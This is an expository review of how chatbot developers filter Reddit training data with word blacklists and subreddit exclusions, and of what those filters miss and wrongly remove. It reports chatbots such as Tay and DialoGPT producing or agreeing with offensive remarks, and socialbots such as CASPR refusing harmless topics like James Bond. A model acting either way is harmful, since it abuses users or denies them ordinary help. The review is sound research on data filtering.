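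Other comments are offensive only as replies. If someone asks, "Is my brother as thick as he looks?" and the reply is "Thicker," a filter that checks only the reply, as DialoGPT's published rule did, has nothing to match. A filter that also checks the question would need "thick" on its list, and would then delete harmless comments too, including a lot of cooking advice. *The Constant in HATE* (2024), a study of toxicity across topics and languages on Reddit, collected the surrounding threads as well as the comments likely to be toxic, because the threads may contain irony, stereotypes and implicit hate that are less obvious in isolation.

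Finally, people invent new words and give old ones new meanings. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of posts from November 2022 to June 2026 in 25 subreddits about AI, lists several derogatory names that have spread with the argument over AI. "Clanker" means an AI system, an "AI bro" is someone who promotes AI, and a "cogsucker" is someone attached to a chatbot.

These names would cause different problems for a list made in 2018. "Clanker" wouldn't be on it, and a developer updating the list today might still leave the word off because it usually insults a machine. "AI bro" combines two harmless words, so the filter would need to list the whole phrase. A substring filter that lists "sucker" would catch "cogsucker" by luck, but a whole-word filter would miss it.

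In a 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues used language models instead of a word list to find toxic posts. They tested eight models on 766 posts, of which human readers had judged 112 toxic. The models found between 38% and 98% of the toxic posts, but half the posts flagged by the model that found 98% weren't toxic. Even with written definitions and rules, the model they chose for the full study, GPT-5.4-mini, missed about a fifth of the toxic posts (79% recall), and 27% of the posts it flagged weren't toxic (73% precision). Posts about AI may be harder to judge than average, though, because angry criticism of a company isn't necessarily toxic.

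The same study shows the limits of word matching on a task other than finding abuse. Zhang and colleagues searched the posts for actions against AI, such as using software that disguises artworks from image models. Their search patterns found practically every post about those tools, which have distinctive names like Glaze and Nightshade, but only 9% of posts about opting out of AI training, which often name no tool. Nobody was trying to avoid detection, but word matching still failed when people described something without naming it.

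### Adding more words

Adding a word to the blacklist can catch insults it missed, but it also causes false alarms. Khatri and colleagues discuss this problem with "devil", which appears in one of the missed insults, a sentence of the form "Z is the devil". They make the same point about "ugly" in the Alexa Prize report. A word list can't distinguish such insults from harmless phrases like "the devil is in the details" and "ugly Christmas jumper".

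The obvious slurs and obscenities go on a list first, so each word added later tends to flag more harmless text for every sensitive utterance it catches. As an invented example, if Amazon had added ten words like "devil", and each had caught 20 more sensitive utterances and flagged 80 harmless ones, the list would have caught about 573 of the 1,517 sensitive utterances (38% recall). Its precision would have fallen from 99% to 42%, meaning most of what the filter deleted would have been harmless.

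Ram and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they tried keyword and pattern matching for the first Alexa Prize. A broad list had poor precision, while a carefully chosen one had poor recall. Amazon's first system for monitoring the socialbots' replies still used a blacklist. Ram and colleagues report that offensive replies remained infrequent during the competition, but if they relied mainly on that system for the count, they would have missed many offensive replies that contained no listed word.

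A team at the University of Wrocław had similar trouble in 2017 with Poetwannabe, a chatbot that tied for first place in a research competition. One part, a retrieval system, stored pairs of consecutive Reddit comments, found the pair whose first comment most resembled the user's message, and replied with the second. Chorowski, Łańcucki and colleagues (2018) write in *A Talker Ensemble* that they "quickly found" that a list of forbidden words, mainly curses, was "not sufficient".

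They then trained a neural network to rate the toxicity of each pair and, like Amazon, used the word list to make the training data. They labelled a pair as toxic if either comment contained a forbidden term, then removed the forbidden terms from a copy of the pair and labelled that as toxic too. From "You pathetic idiot, learn to read", the network would also get "You pathetic, learn to read" as a toxic example, which could teach it that "pathetic" and "learn to read" are signs of toxicity.

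The method assumes that toxic words usually appear in toxic surroundings, which Chorowski and colleagues acknowledge is a guess. On Reddit they often don't. For example, "That was a damn good film" would become "That was a good film" but keep its toxic label. The team kept only pairs to which the network gave a toxicity probability below 0.4. They don't report how many bad pairs this removed or missed, so their experience is stronger evidence against the word list than for their replacement.

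Poetwannabe also checked its finished replies against a large blacklist, but it could use a listed word if the user had already typed it. Chorowski and colleagues wanted the chatbot to be able to respond to sensitive topics but never to raise them. This rule is sensible for a word like "suicide" but less so for a slur, because the chatbot can repeat any slur the user types.

### Offensive comments in ordinary subreddits

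Excluding subreddits can remove the sarcasm and disguised spellings that a word list misses. This works well if offensive comments are concentrated in a few subreddits that the developer can identify, but they are only partly concentrated.

Kumar and colleagues studied 1.8 billion Reddit comments from January 2020 to June 2021, after removing very short, very long and non-English ones. They found that 0.8% were toxic, about 14 million comments, and that 51,000 subreddits, or 22%, contained at least one, including every subreddit with more than 100,000 comments. That is expected, since a subreddit of that size would have about 800 toxic comments at the average rate, but it means that excluding the worst subreddits still leaves toxic comments in the rest.

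The 0.8% is probably too low. Kumar and colleagues set a high threshold to be confident about the comments they counted. They picked out accounts that had posted at least one comment with a severe toxicity score above 0.9, then counted those accounts' comments with scores above 0.8. When they checked a sample by hand, 72% were toxic. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.8, they would have counted 64 million comments, or 3.9%, of which 56% were toxic in another sample. That suggests about 2.2% of all comments were toxic ones from these accounts alone. They also left out subreddits tagged as 18+, so their results describe the part of Reddit that a cautious developer would be most likely to keep.

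The subreddits with the highest proportions of toxic comments tend to be small, with tens or hundreds of users, although up to 30% of comments were toxic in some very active ones. A developer who checks only large, well-known subreddits will therefore miss many of the worst.

Data from *Anti-AI in the Wild* can be used to calculate how many toxic posts a subreddit exclusion would miss in discussions of AI. Zhang and colleagues compared 21 subreddits devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI with four general ones, such as r/ChatGPT and r/singularity. In the first group, 30.0% of posts were toxic, and in the second, 4.4%. But the general subreddits are much bigger, and they contained 12,002 of the 31,409 toxic posts. A developer who excluded all 21 subreddits in the first group would still have 38% of the toxic posts.

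These counts come from GPT-5.4-mini's labels, and false alarms matter more in the general subreddits, where truly toxic posts are rare. The real share left behind could therefore be smaller than 38%, though only a very large error would make it negligible.

Subreddit names don't help much either. A developer might suspect r/FuckAI from its name but not r/DefendingAIArt, which sounds like a place for artists. Yet r/DefendingAIArt supplied 94% of the posts in a group of four pro-AI subreddits where 35.6% of posts were toxic. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) found slightly higher average toxicity in three political subreddits than on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. A developer who would never train a chatbot on Truth Social might still include a political subreddit without much thought.

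Excluding people instead of subreddits has a different problem, because most of what abusive users write is harmless. The accounts that Kumar and colleagues identified as abusive were 3.1% of those that posted, and they wrote a third of all comments. About 14 million of their 559 million comments, or 2.5%, counted as toxic. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* removes an author when more than 12% of their posts trigger a classifier. That rule would probably spare most of these people, although the two studies used different classifiers and the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Kumar and colleagues found that 71% of the abusive accounts had posted only a handful of toxic comments, and that these accounts wrote 71% of the toxic comments.

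### Where people go after a ban

Lists of banned subreddits are an obvious starting point for exclusion, and Dolma's developers used several. Excluding those subreddits removes what people wrote there, but not what the same people usually also wrote in other subreddits.

In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 subreddits, including r/The_Donald, in the "Great Ban". Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, followed 16,828 regular members of the 15 most popular ones. Before the ban, they had posted 2.2 million comments in those 15 subreddits and 8.2 million in the rest of Reddit. The data for the banned subreddits stop before the ban, so the first figure covers a somewhat shorter period, but even after a generous correction for this, around 70% of the members' comments were outside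 the 15 subreddits. A developer who excluded all 15 would have kept these comments unless another filter removed them.

Most of those comments were probably fine. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, members who stayed on Reddit after the ban had averaged 0.147 outside the banned subreddits before it, compared with 0.120 for a group drawn from r/AskReddit, r/worldnews and r/politics. So members of the banned subreddits were only somewhat ruder than other people when they commented elsewhere.

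After the ban, 15.6% of the members stopped posting on Reddit. They had been more toxic on average than those who stayed. To separate the ban's effect on the remaining members from general trends on Reddit, Cima and colleagues compared the change in their toxicity scores with the change in the comparison group's. Average toxicity fell by 4.1%, but 5% of the users increased their scores by more than 0.1, a large jump from an average of about 0.15. These users generally didn't become more active or attract more attention, which limited the damage. In the seven months after the ban, the remaining members posted 5.6 million comments, all in subreddits that Reddit hadn't closed.

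Research on earlier bans was less encouraging. *To Act or React?* (Habib, Bin Musa and colleagues, 2019) examined subreddits that Reddit banned or quarantined between 2015 and 2018. It found no significant change in how often members posted offensive comments afterwards, and members of banned subreddits remained very active in other hateful ones. *The Great Ban* (2024) cites another study in which a considerable portion of users moved to other subreddits and doubled their posting. The studies may disagree about toxicity partly because they used different classifiers and looked at different bans, and because a fall of 4% is easy to miss. None of them suggests that developers could safely stop checking comments from most of a subreddit's members after Reddit bans it.

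Where the members of a banned subreddit go may depend on what kind of group they belonged to. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) looked at four waves of Reddit bans from 2015 to 2020 and their effects on Voat, a similar site that took in many of the displaced users. Loosely organised groups spread out into Voat's general forums, while groups with a shared ideology gathered in forums of their own. The Voat data can't show whether people who stayed on Reddit behaved in the same way. If they did, a developer could exclude an ideological group's new subreddit after finding it, but a group scattered across general subreddits would be much harder to exclude.

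### Lists that go out of date

Subreddits also change while keeping their names. Habib and colleagues measured this by comparing the vocabulary and active users of about 3,000 popular subreddits from month to month. Most never became stable, whatever their age. r/enoughsandersspam began as a place to mock and harass supporters of the American politician Bernie Sanders, but became a pro-Sanders community in late 2018 after new moderators took it over. An exclusion list made before the takeover would have removed the new community's comments because of what different people had written earlier.

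Failing to exclude a hateful subreddit is more dangerous than excluding a harmless one. Subreddits typically changed sharply just before Reddit banned them, so a developer who had checked one a year earlier might have found little wrong with it. Reddit was also slow to act. Habib and colleagues describe a series of bans that followed bad publicity. They also identified 118 subreddits that users and journalists had often reported for hateful content but that Reddit had neither banned nor quarantined, so a developer who relied on Reddit's bans would have included all of them.

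A list of excluded subreddits misses any created after the list was made. The first post in r/antiai dates from March 2025, and the subreddit received 47,035 posts in the next 15 months, according to Zhang and colleagues. Closed subreddits can also return under another name. Reddit banned r/incels in November 2017 for encouraging violence against women. By April 2018, a spin-off called r/Braincels was in the news because users there had praised the man accused of the Toronto van attack.

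An ageing list matters most for an answer engine, because it searches for new posts every day.

### Choosing subreddits with the same word list

Ranking subreddits by their blacklisted words, as Amazon's staff did, takes little effort because nobody has to read thousands of forums. But using that ranking to choose which subreddits to exclude has a serious weakness, because the subreddit filter then misses the same kinds of content as the word list.

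Suppose football fans in one subreddit swear at referees, while people in another argue in polite, grammatical sentences that members of an ethnic minority shouldn't be allowed to vote. The first has far more blacklisted words, so the ranking puts it near the top and the developer excludes it. The second ranks low and stays in. When the developer then runs the word blacklist on the remaining comments, it misses the racist ones too, because it looks for the same words that the ranking counted.

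The thresholds are also looser than they sound. A subreddit could qualify as one of Amazon's least sensitive even if almost 0.2% of its words were on the blacklist. At about 11 words per comment, that is roughly one blacklisted word in every 45 comments.

Khatri and colleagues used their ranking to find training examples, not to decide what a chatbot could learn from, and it worked surprisingly well for that. The classifier from the first version had a recall of 85.4%, more than three times that of the list used to build it. It could improve on the list because subreddits with a lot of swearing also contain insults without swearing. Politely hateful subreddits lack the swearing that would flag them. If any were among the 2,802 subreddits with the fewest listed words, the classifier learned from them as examples of harmless conversation.

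One way to avoid this circularity is to look at who posts in a subreddit instead of which words they use. Habib and colleagues tried to predict whether a subreddit would end up in their banned, hateful or ordinary group. The strongest clue was how many of its users also posted in subreddits already known to be banned or hateful. Using data from only the first quarter of each subreddit's life, their best model was right 89% of the time, compared with 58% for always guessing "ordinary". A developer could use the same clue to find suspicious subreddits that contain few bad words. But the model learned from Reddit's bans and from complaints by users and journalists, so it may be poor at recognising a kind of hateful subreddit that none of them had noticed.

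## What do these filters remove that they should keep?

When a filter wrongly deletes a comment from training data, the chatbot's users can't tell. Such mistakes are easier to notice when a similar filter runs during a conversation, because the chatbot refuses to discuss something harmless the user said.

### James Bond and Mario Kart

CASPR was a socialbot from the University of Texas at Dallas that competed in the fourth Alexa Prize. The contest rules required every bot to filter out offensive remarks, as well as potentially sensitive ones on twelve subjects, including medicine, finance, religion and "society". Basu, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe in *CASPR* the blacklist they compiled for these subjects and ran on what users said. It included "bond" as a financial term, so CASPR refused to go on when users mentioned James Bond, even though films were one of the main topics the team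 had prepared it to discuss. Users became frustrated by these refusals.

Basu and colleagues then relaxed the filter. They used recorded conversations to make a list of exceptions, such as "share", "oh my god" and "Chinese food", which suggests that "Chinese" was on the blacklist. They also made the program treat a recognised name as a single unit, so that "James Bond" no longer matched "bond". This only works when the program recognises the name, and in a test it found 63% of film titles. They also used a classifier to identify factual questions and let all of them through. That change probably prevented many needless refusals, but it could also let through medical questions that are risky to answer, such as "How much ibuprofen can I take at once?"

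Viola, a socialbot from the University of Southern California, took part in the same contest. Cho, Shbita and colleagues (2021) found in *Viola* that the offensive-speech classifier in Amazon's toolkit flagged "i kicked his butt in Mario Kart" and even "justin you", so replacing a word blacklist with a classifier doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of mistake. The team switched to a free classifier called Detoxify, which was more accurate on their test data, though they don't give the figures. Viola gave a stock reply expressing discomfort when a user's remark scored above a threshold, so a false alarm made it sound offended by something harmless.

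Substring matching also blocks harmless words that happen to contain an offensive string. Veale (2024) notes in *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails* that WordFilter, a free blacklist Darius Kazemi wrote for Twitter bots, blocks "snigger", "homology" and the English town of Scunthorpe. Veale also describes a 2016 Coca-Cola campaign that let people caption animated images. Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through the campaign's app and found that it rejected "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco". Few of the blocked words were offensive alone, but people could have used many of them in a racist joke or an attack on the company.

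Amazon's list of 800 offensive words, by contrast, raised hardly any false alarms in the company's own test. The lists that blocked "bond" and "taco" were meant to keep out whole subjects or anything that might embarrass a brand, and such lists are much more likely to include ordinary words.

### What one word list removed from the web

Most evidence about who loses out from filtering concerns web pages, not Reddit. The best-known study, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), audits C4, the collection that Google researchers filtered with Shutterstock's word list. It compares C4 with a version cleaned the same way but without the word list.

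The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), but those documents contained 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens (21%). On average, a removed document was more than three times as long as one that stayed. Longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. This should be less of a problem on Reddit, where comments are usually much shorter than web pages.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. "Sex" is on the blacklist, so the filter would remove a page about sex differences in heart disease just as it would remove pornography.

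They also searched for 22 kinds of words that describe people's identity, and found that the list was most likely to remove documents mentioning sexual orientation. Some of the removed documents were about same-sex marriage or dating. In a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the removals in this small sample were correct if the aim was to remove pornography and abuse, but a model trained on what remains would still see less ordinary discussion of gay people's lives.

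### African American English

The audit's largest differences were between varieties of English. Dodge and colleagues used a program trained on 60 million tweets to estimate which variety each document was written in. The word list removed 42% of documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

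African American English has its own grammar and is used by many African Americans and some other people. In it, "He be driving" means that he drives regularly. Nothing in that sentence would match a list of obscenities, so the grammar can't be the direct reason for the difference.

Reclaimed slurs are probably part of the reason. These are insults that members of the targeted group have started using among themselves, often in a friendly way. The word list includes the spelling of the n-word that ends in "a", and Dodge and colleagues cite research in which people found that word less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. A blacklist can't take the speaker into account, and a developer working with a comment file usually knows only the writer's username.

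A later study, *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), casts some doubt on the 42% figure. The researchers used the same dialect program on C4 and got similar results, with counts implying that the list removed about 37% of the documents classed as African American English. But they also asked three native speakers to read some of the documents the program had picked out. The readers found features of African American English in only 45% of those given a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, and in just 23% of those given the highest probabilities. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne.

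So the 42% covers a mixture of African American English and pages that merely share some of its vocabulary. Rap lyrics are likely to contain listed words and may account for much of the difference. The removal rate for everyday writing in African American English could be lower or higher, and these figures don't show which.

The word list is not the only evidence that filters remove more of this variety. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality. Most were more likely to keep white mainstream English than this variety, particularly in song lyrics and social media, which is the closest of their sources to Reddit.

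Without the filters, the training data still wouldn't represent African American English fairly. Deas and colleagues estimate that more than a quarter of the African American English texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to imitate and may reinforce harmful stereotypes, though their readers often disagreed about which ones.

### Women and transgender people

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on web pages collected in August 2024. They found the names of people in five samples of about 103,000 documents each, looked them up in Wikidata, a public database, and measured how many mentions of four groups each filter removed. Their "post-colonial" groups include ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

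| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
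| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The first five filters are meant to remove harmful text. The Shutterstock list removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of Western men, and two of the classifiers removed them at least three times the rate. The difference was negligible with Perspective.

Part of the difference comes from pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was "pornographic actor", which wasn't among the most common before filtering. A developer who removes pornography will remove more mentions of women than of men if more women are named in it. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad, but point out that it still leaves women less well represented.

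Other removals are harder to defend. "Married to" and "slave" were among the most frequent matches for the HateBase slur list, and filtering out "slave" would remove a great deal of discussion of history.

The last two filters in the table screen for quality rather than harm. One keeps pages that resemble Wikipedia, and the other keeps pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. They removed far more text, and more men than women, but they aren't a substitute for a toxicity filter, since the one based on Reddit links kept 69% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged.

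*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, looked at words for groups instead of names of individuals. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of sentences with transgender mentions, compared with 48.5% of those with cisgender (not transgender) mentions. The study counted only sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged, so these figures don't show that the list would remove three-quarters of everything written about transgender people. The HateBase list flagged a slightly smaller share of transgender mentions than cisgender ones, 3.5% compared with 5.7%, because it doesn't contain the relevant vocabulary. A developer's choice of list can therefore change which group's mentions are filtered out more often.

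The study also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's input or output. All three flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. If a developer filters the training data with the Shutterstock list and then uses one of these guardrails as an output filter, the guardrail could suppress some of what the model learned despite the list.

Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. One sentence praised two characters in a story, a drag queen and a "baby dyke". But the researchers picked many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, which are likely to be borderline. The figure is good evidence that the filters make many mistakes in difficult cases, but it probably overstates how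 often they are wrong in general.

### Subreddits where people discuss their own lives

Removing a subreddit can do more damage than removing the same number of comments from across Reddit, because a subreddit may contain much of what a particular group has written about itself. There seems to be no published count of how many subreddits for women, religious minorities or gay people developers have excluded, but the methods they use to choose subreddits make such mistakes likely.

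Amazon's cut-off for a sensitive subreddit, 1.0% blacklisted words, works out at about one such word in every nine comments. A subreddit where women quote the messages that strange men send them could easily reach that level. So could one where lesbians use a reclaimed slur for themselves, or where Muslims describe being shouted at in the street. Each insult would count, whether people were insulting others or describing what had happened to them.

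If a subreddit for lesbians had been among the 144 sensitive subreddits, the first classifier that Amazon trained with its subreddit ranking could have spread the mistake further by learning to treat the word "lesbian" as a warning sign.

Dolma's developers excluded subreddits by their NSFW labels instead of counting words, but this method penalises communities that label their posts carefully. Members of a support group for survivors of sexual assault might use the label to warn one another about upsetting posts, which could push the group over Dolma's 10% limit. Researchers could count the support groups on Dolma's public list.

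The best Reddit evidence on sexual subreddits comes from Kumar and colleagues, who studied toxic accounts using scores from the Perspective classifier. When they checked the results by hand, they noticed that many high-scoring comments were sexually explicit and came from subreddits tagged 18+. In r/gonewild, for example, adults post nude pictures of themselves and often invite sexual replies. Perspective can score these replies as severely toxic even though the poster invited them.

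Kumar and colleagues left out all 79 million comments from subreddits tagged 18+, which made up 3.6% of their data. They were studying harassment and didn't want to label people as abusive for taking part in consensual conversations. They acknowledged that some harassment probably occurs in those subreddits.

A developer building a general chatbot might reasonably exclude the same subreddits for their sexual content, since sexual replies are unsuitable for most users even when nobody is being abused. But if the developer treats the high scores as proof of abuse, a classifier trained on those comments may learn to label all talk about sex as hostile, including a question about contraception.

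Kumar and colleagues also checked how often the classifier was wrong about ordinary users. They read 200 comments with a severe toxicity score of about 0.8, all from accounts that had never posted anything above 0.9. Only 29% were toxic, compared with 72% for the accounts they classed as abusive. A developer who deletes every comment above a fixed score will therefore be wrong much more often about people who are usually polite.

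### Chatbots that can't talk about race

Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018), in *Let's Talk About Race*, argue that blacklists make chatbots bad at important conversations about race, as well as removing some good text by accident. They were responding to the failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Within a day of its release in March 2016, users had taught it to post racist and antisemitic abuse. Many bot developers were astonished that Microsoft apparently hadn't used a blacklist.

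Schlesinger and colleagues think a blacklist would have been a poor remedy, first because a list broad enough to catch most racist language also removes the names of the people that language targets. A filter that looks for "paki" anywhere in a text also blocks "Pakistan". Kazemi, who wrote WordFilter, had said he was willing to lose that word to avoid missing slurs. A chatbot with this filter can't mention a country of more than 200 million people or talk to someone about their family there.

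Their second objection is that racism doesn't consist of a set of words. They quote the writer Gloria Naylor, whose relatives used the n-word among themselves in a way that took away its power to degrade them. Naylor observed that racism would survive if white people stopped saying the word. A blacklist would remove the relatives' conversation but keep a politely worded argument that they were inferior.

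The third part of the argument is that chatbots need to learn how people talk about race, and racist talk is only a small part of that. People also discuss history and music, and parents explain to their children what being Black or Asian may mean in their town. Schlesinger and colleagues want developers to collect such conversations on purpose, pay the people who produce them fairly, and train chatbots on them. They also suggest letting a chatbot pass difficult subjects to another with more specialised knowledge.

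Their evidence is mostly a few conversations with Zo, Microsoft's successor to Tay. In September 2017 they told Zo that they loved A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that combines hip-hop with First Nations music, and asked it to look the group up. When they asked what it had found, Zo replied "Choctaw". The Choctaw come from the southeast of what is now the United States, while the group's members are of Cayuga and Ojibway descent. Zo also recognised many white electronic musicians but struggled with Black hip-hop artists.

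A blacklist may not have caused these failures. Zo gave an ignorant answer rather than refusing to discuss the group, which could have come from gaps in its data or its limited ability to follow a conversation. Schlesinger and colleagues didn't compare chatbots trained with and without a blacklist, so they only inferred the link between the filter and the bad conversation. The C4 audit later made one step of that inference more plausible by showing that a word list removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities.

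Chatbots have improved a lot since 2018, and the leading ones can now discuss the history of racism at length. They learn from far more varied text than Zo did, so a blacklist on one source does less harm. The argument still applies to small models trained mainly on filtered comments, and to any chatbot with a blacklist on its output.

### Models that have never seen abuse

A related claim is that filtering leaves a model unprepared for abusive users. If the filters remove every insult from the training data, the model has no examples of how people respond to one. It might not recognize an insult, or might repeat it.

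In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (2023), Lu, Korshuk and colleagues at Chai Research, which runs a chatbot app, describe training their chatbots in two stages. They started with models trained on general text, including unsafe text, so that the models would learn what abuse looks like. They then trained the models further on safer text so that they would learn to avoid producing it.

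The team measured how many new users returned to the app after 30 days. They didn't test the claim itself, because that would have required a model trained only on safe text. Compared with the starting model, 20.6% more users returned when the team trained the chatbot on safe corrections suggested by users. Training on all the corrections, including unsafe ones, raised the increase to 27.6%. Training on all the corrections and adding a moderation filter when the chatbot was in use gave the largest increase, 34.5%.

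This suggests that a company can keep more of its training data and rely on a later check without losing users. User retention is a poor measure of abuse, though, because people may return to an app for many reasons, and a chatbot that plays along with an abusive user might keep that user longest.

Research on recognising toxic text provides better support. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Longpre and colleagues (2024) found that removing toxic text from a model's training data made the model worse at classifying toxicity. A model that can't recognise an insult is unlikely to respond to it well. Recognising insults isn't enough, though, as Tay encountered plenty of abuse and learned to imitate it.

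The useful examples are therefore good replies to abuse, not abuse in general. Reddit contains both good and bad replies, and a filter that checks only the replies for listed words can keep either kind. Experiments that deliberately add toxic text to training data come closer to testing whether exposure to it helps.

A developer can also avoid the problem by not letting the model answer abuse. Viola gave a stock reply instead. CASPR told jokes from a collection of 272 clean ones for children when a user made several offensive remarks in a row. Both methods depend on a filter to recognise the abuse, so any abuse the filter misses still goes to the model.

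### When a needless refusal is worth it

Developers have a good reply to many of these complaints, which is that they could reasonably accept many needless refusals to prevent one racial slur. A child is briefly annoyed when a smart speaker refuses to discuss James Bond, but a slur may hurt the child, lead the parents to stop using the speaker and put the company in the news.

If a developer considers one slur as bad as 500 needless refusals, adding a word to the output filter makes sense as long as it causes fewer than 500 needless refusals for each slur it blocks. So a list with low precision can still be a good one. Veale calls short lists ineffective and long ones puritanical, but still concludes from Tay that no program that generates text should run without a blacklist.

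Kazemi's willingness to lose "Pakistan" is also easier to understand in its original setting, where WordFilter checked posts that Twitter bots were about to publish. If it rejected one, the bot could write another without keeping anyone waiting, whereas a user who asks a chatbot about Pakistan expects an answer.

The reply is less convincing for training data. A false alarm in an output filter blocks one answer, but removing a subject from the training data affects every later conversation about it and is much harder to undo. It also justifies blocking slurs much more clearly than blocking subjects. Very few children need a chatbot to say the n-word, but many will ask about religion or why people are treated differently because of their skin colour.

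The total number of refusals also doesn't show who gets them. Five hundred needless refusals would be a minor nuisance if they were spread across all users, but most of the refusals from a filter that blocks "Pakistan" will go to people with some connection to the country. Some of those people are children, and a child whose chatbot won't talk about where their grandparents live may conclude that something is wrong with the place.

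## How often do models trained on filtered Reddit data still give offensive replies?

In tests from 2020 to 2022, DialoGPT gave almost no offensive replies to polite small talk, but about a quarter of its replies to offensive comments were offensive. Few of its offensive replies contained a word anyone would blacklist.

Zhang and colleagues filtered DialoGPT's Reddit data with a word blacklist and by excluding subreddits, but they still withheld the code that generates replies because of "occasional toxic outputs". This code, called a decoder, uses the model's probabilities for each possible next word to choose words until the reply is complete. Anyone who downloaded DialoGPT had to supply a decoder, but standard ones were free, and other researchers were soon publishing tests of the model's replies. Microsoft's own demonstration was open only to invited users and had extra controls on toxicity.

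Zhang and colleagues warned, as Microsoft did on the project page, that DialoGPT might agree with offensive statements. They called this a known problem with conversation models trained on large amounts of real text, but gave no figures for how often it happened.

Microsoft filtered Reddit data more strictly for GODEL, a later model also trained on it. According to *GODEL* (2022), the developers used a word blacklist, excluded NSFW and banned subreddits, and removed replies that looked like trolling, for instance because they had many downvotes. This left only a quarter of the data. The developers still warned that the data contained bias and toxicity without "overtly offensive terms", and that GODEL might give harmful replies, especially to people trying to provoke such replies.

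### ToxiChat's 2,000 threads

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured how often DialoGPT agreed with offensive comments. They built a collection called ToxiChat from 2,000 Reddit threads written between May and October 2019. They drew half from all subreddits and half from ten subreddits with many offensive threads. Within each half, they picked 500 threads at random and 500 whose last comment a classifier had labelled offensive.

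They then generated two replies to each thread, one with DialoGPT and one with GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI about 500 times as large. Their prompt for GPT-3 described the text as a conversation between several people on Reddit, so the model was continuing the thread rather than acting as a polite assistant.

Five paid annotators read each thread and its two generated replies. They marked a comment as offensive if it was toxic, rude or disrespectful towards a person or group, whether or not the writer intended it. They also marked whether each comment agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards each earlier comment. Baheti and colleagues counted a reply as offensive, or as agreeing, if at least two of the five annotators marked it that way.

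By this standard, 179 of DialoGPT's 2,000 replies were offensive (9.0%), compared with 389 of GPT-3's (19.5%). Most of these were offensive in themselves, but some were offensive only because they agreed with an offensive comment.

When Reddit users replied to an offensive comment, they agreed with it 41.6% of the time, compared with 12.9% for safe comments. The tendency was weaker in both models, which were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

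Baheti and colleagues suggest that Reddit users hesitate to answer an offensive comment unless they agree with it. Someone disgusted by a racist joke may just downvote it, which gives a model no reply to learn from, while people who enjoyed the joke are more likely to say so. This explanation is only a hypothesis, but the pattern seems to be common on Reddit. The researchers ran their classifiers on 5 million threads and found that users agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with safe ones in each of the six months they checked.

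DialoGPT's published filter checked only the reply, so it would have done little about this. But the unchecked context can't fully explain the model's behaviour, because GPT-3 had the same tendency despite different training data.

The percentages make the labels look more certain than they are. Agreement between annotators was 0.42 for offensiveness and only 0.22 for stance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Combining five people's answers helped a great deal, and on 40 threads the combined labels closely matched a careful annotator's. DialoGPT's replies were particularly hard to judge, partly because about a quarter of them didn't make sense in the conversation.

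The definition of "offensive" was also broad enough to include replies that few companies would withdraw a chatbot over. In a later test, DialoGPT's reply "I'm gonna upvote" counted as offensive because it supported comments mocking someone who sold overpriced breakfast shakes.

Baheti and colleagues also checked the offensive replies against a list of 378 bad words, phrases and patterns. The list matched 66.5% of those written by Reddit users and 39.6% of GPT-3's, but only 3.35% of DialoGPT's (six of the 179). So DialoGPT's blacklist probably stopped the model from learning to swear much. But the list would have missed the other 173 offensive replies if a developer had used it as an output filter.

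The true share may be somewhat higher than 3.35%. In another test, on 500 threads that ended with an offensive comment, 28 of DialoGPT's replies (5.6%) contained a listed word. Even if all 28 were offensive, they would make up less than a fifth of the 148 replies that a classifier flagged.

### Why no word list can catch "I agree"

If someone replies "I agree" to a comment containing a slur, a filter that checks only replies can't catch it without blacklisting the word "agree", which would also remove harmless replies.

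The ToxiChat figures can be used to estimate how many harmless replies a filter would delete if it removed every reply that agreed with a comment. Suppose 5 of every 100 comments are offensive, each comment gets one reply, and people agree at the rates in the study. About two replies will agree with an offensive comment and about 12 with a safe one, so about six of every seven replies the filter deleted would be harmless.

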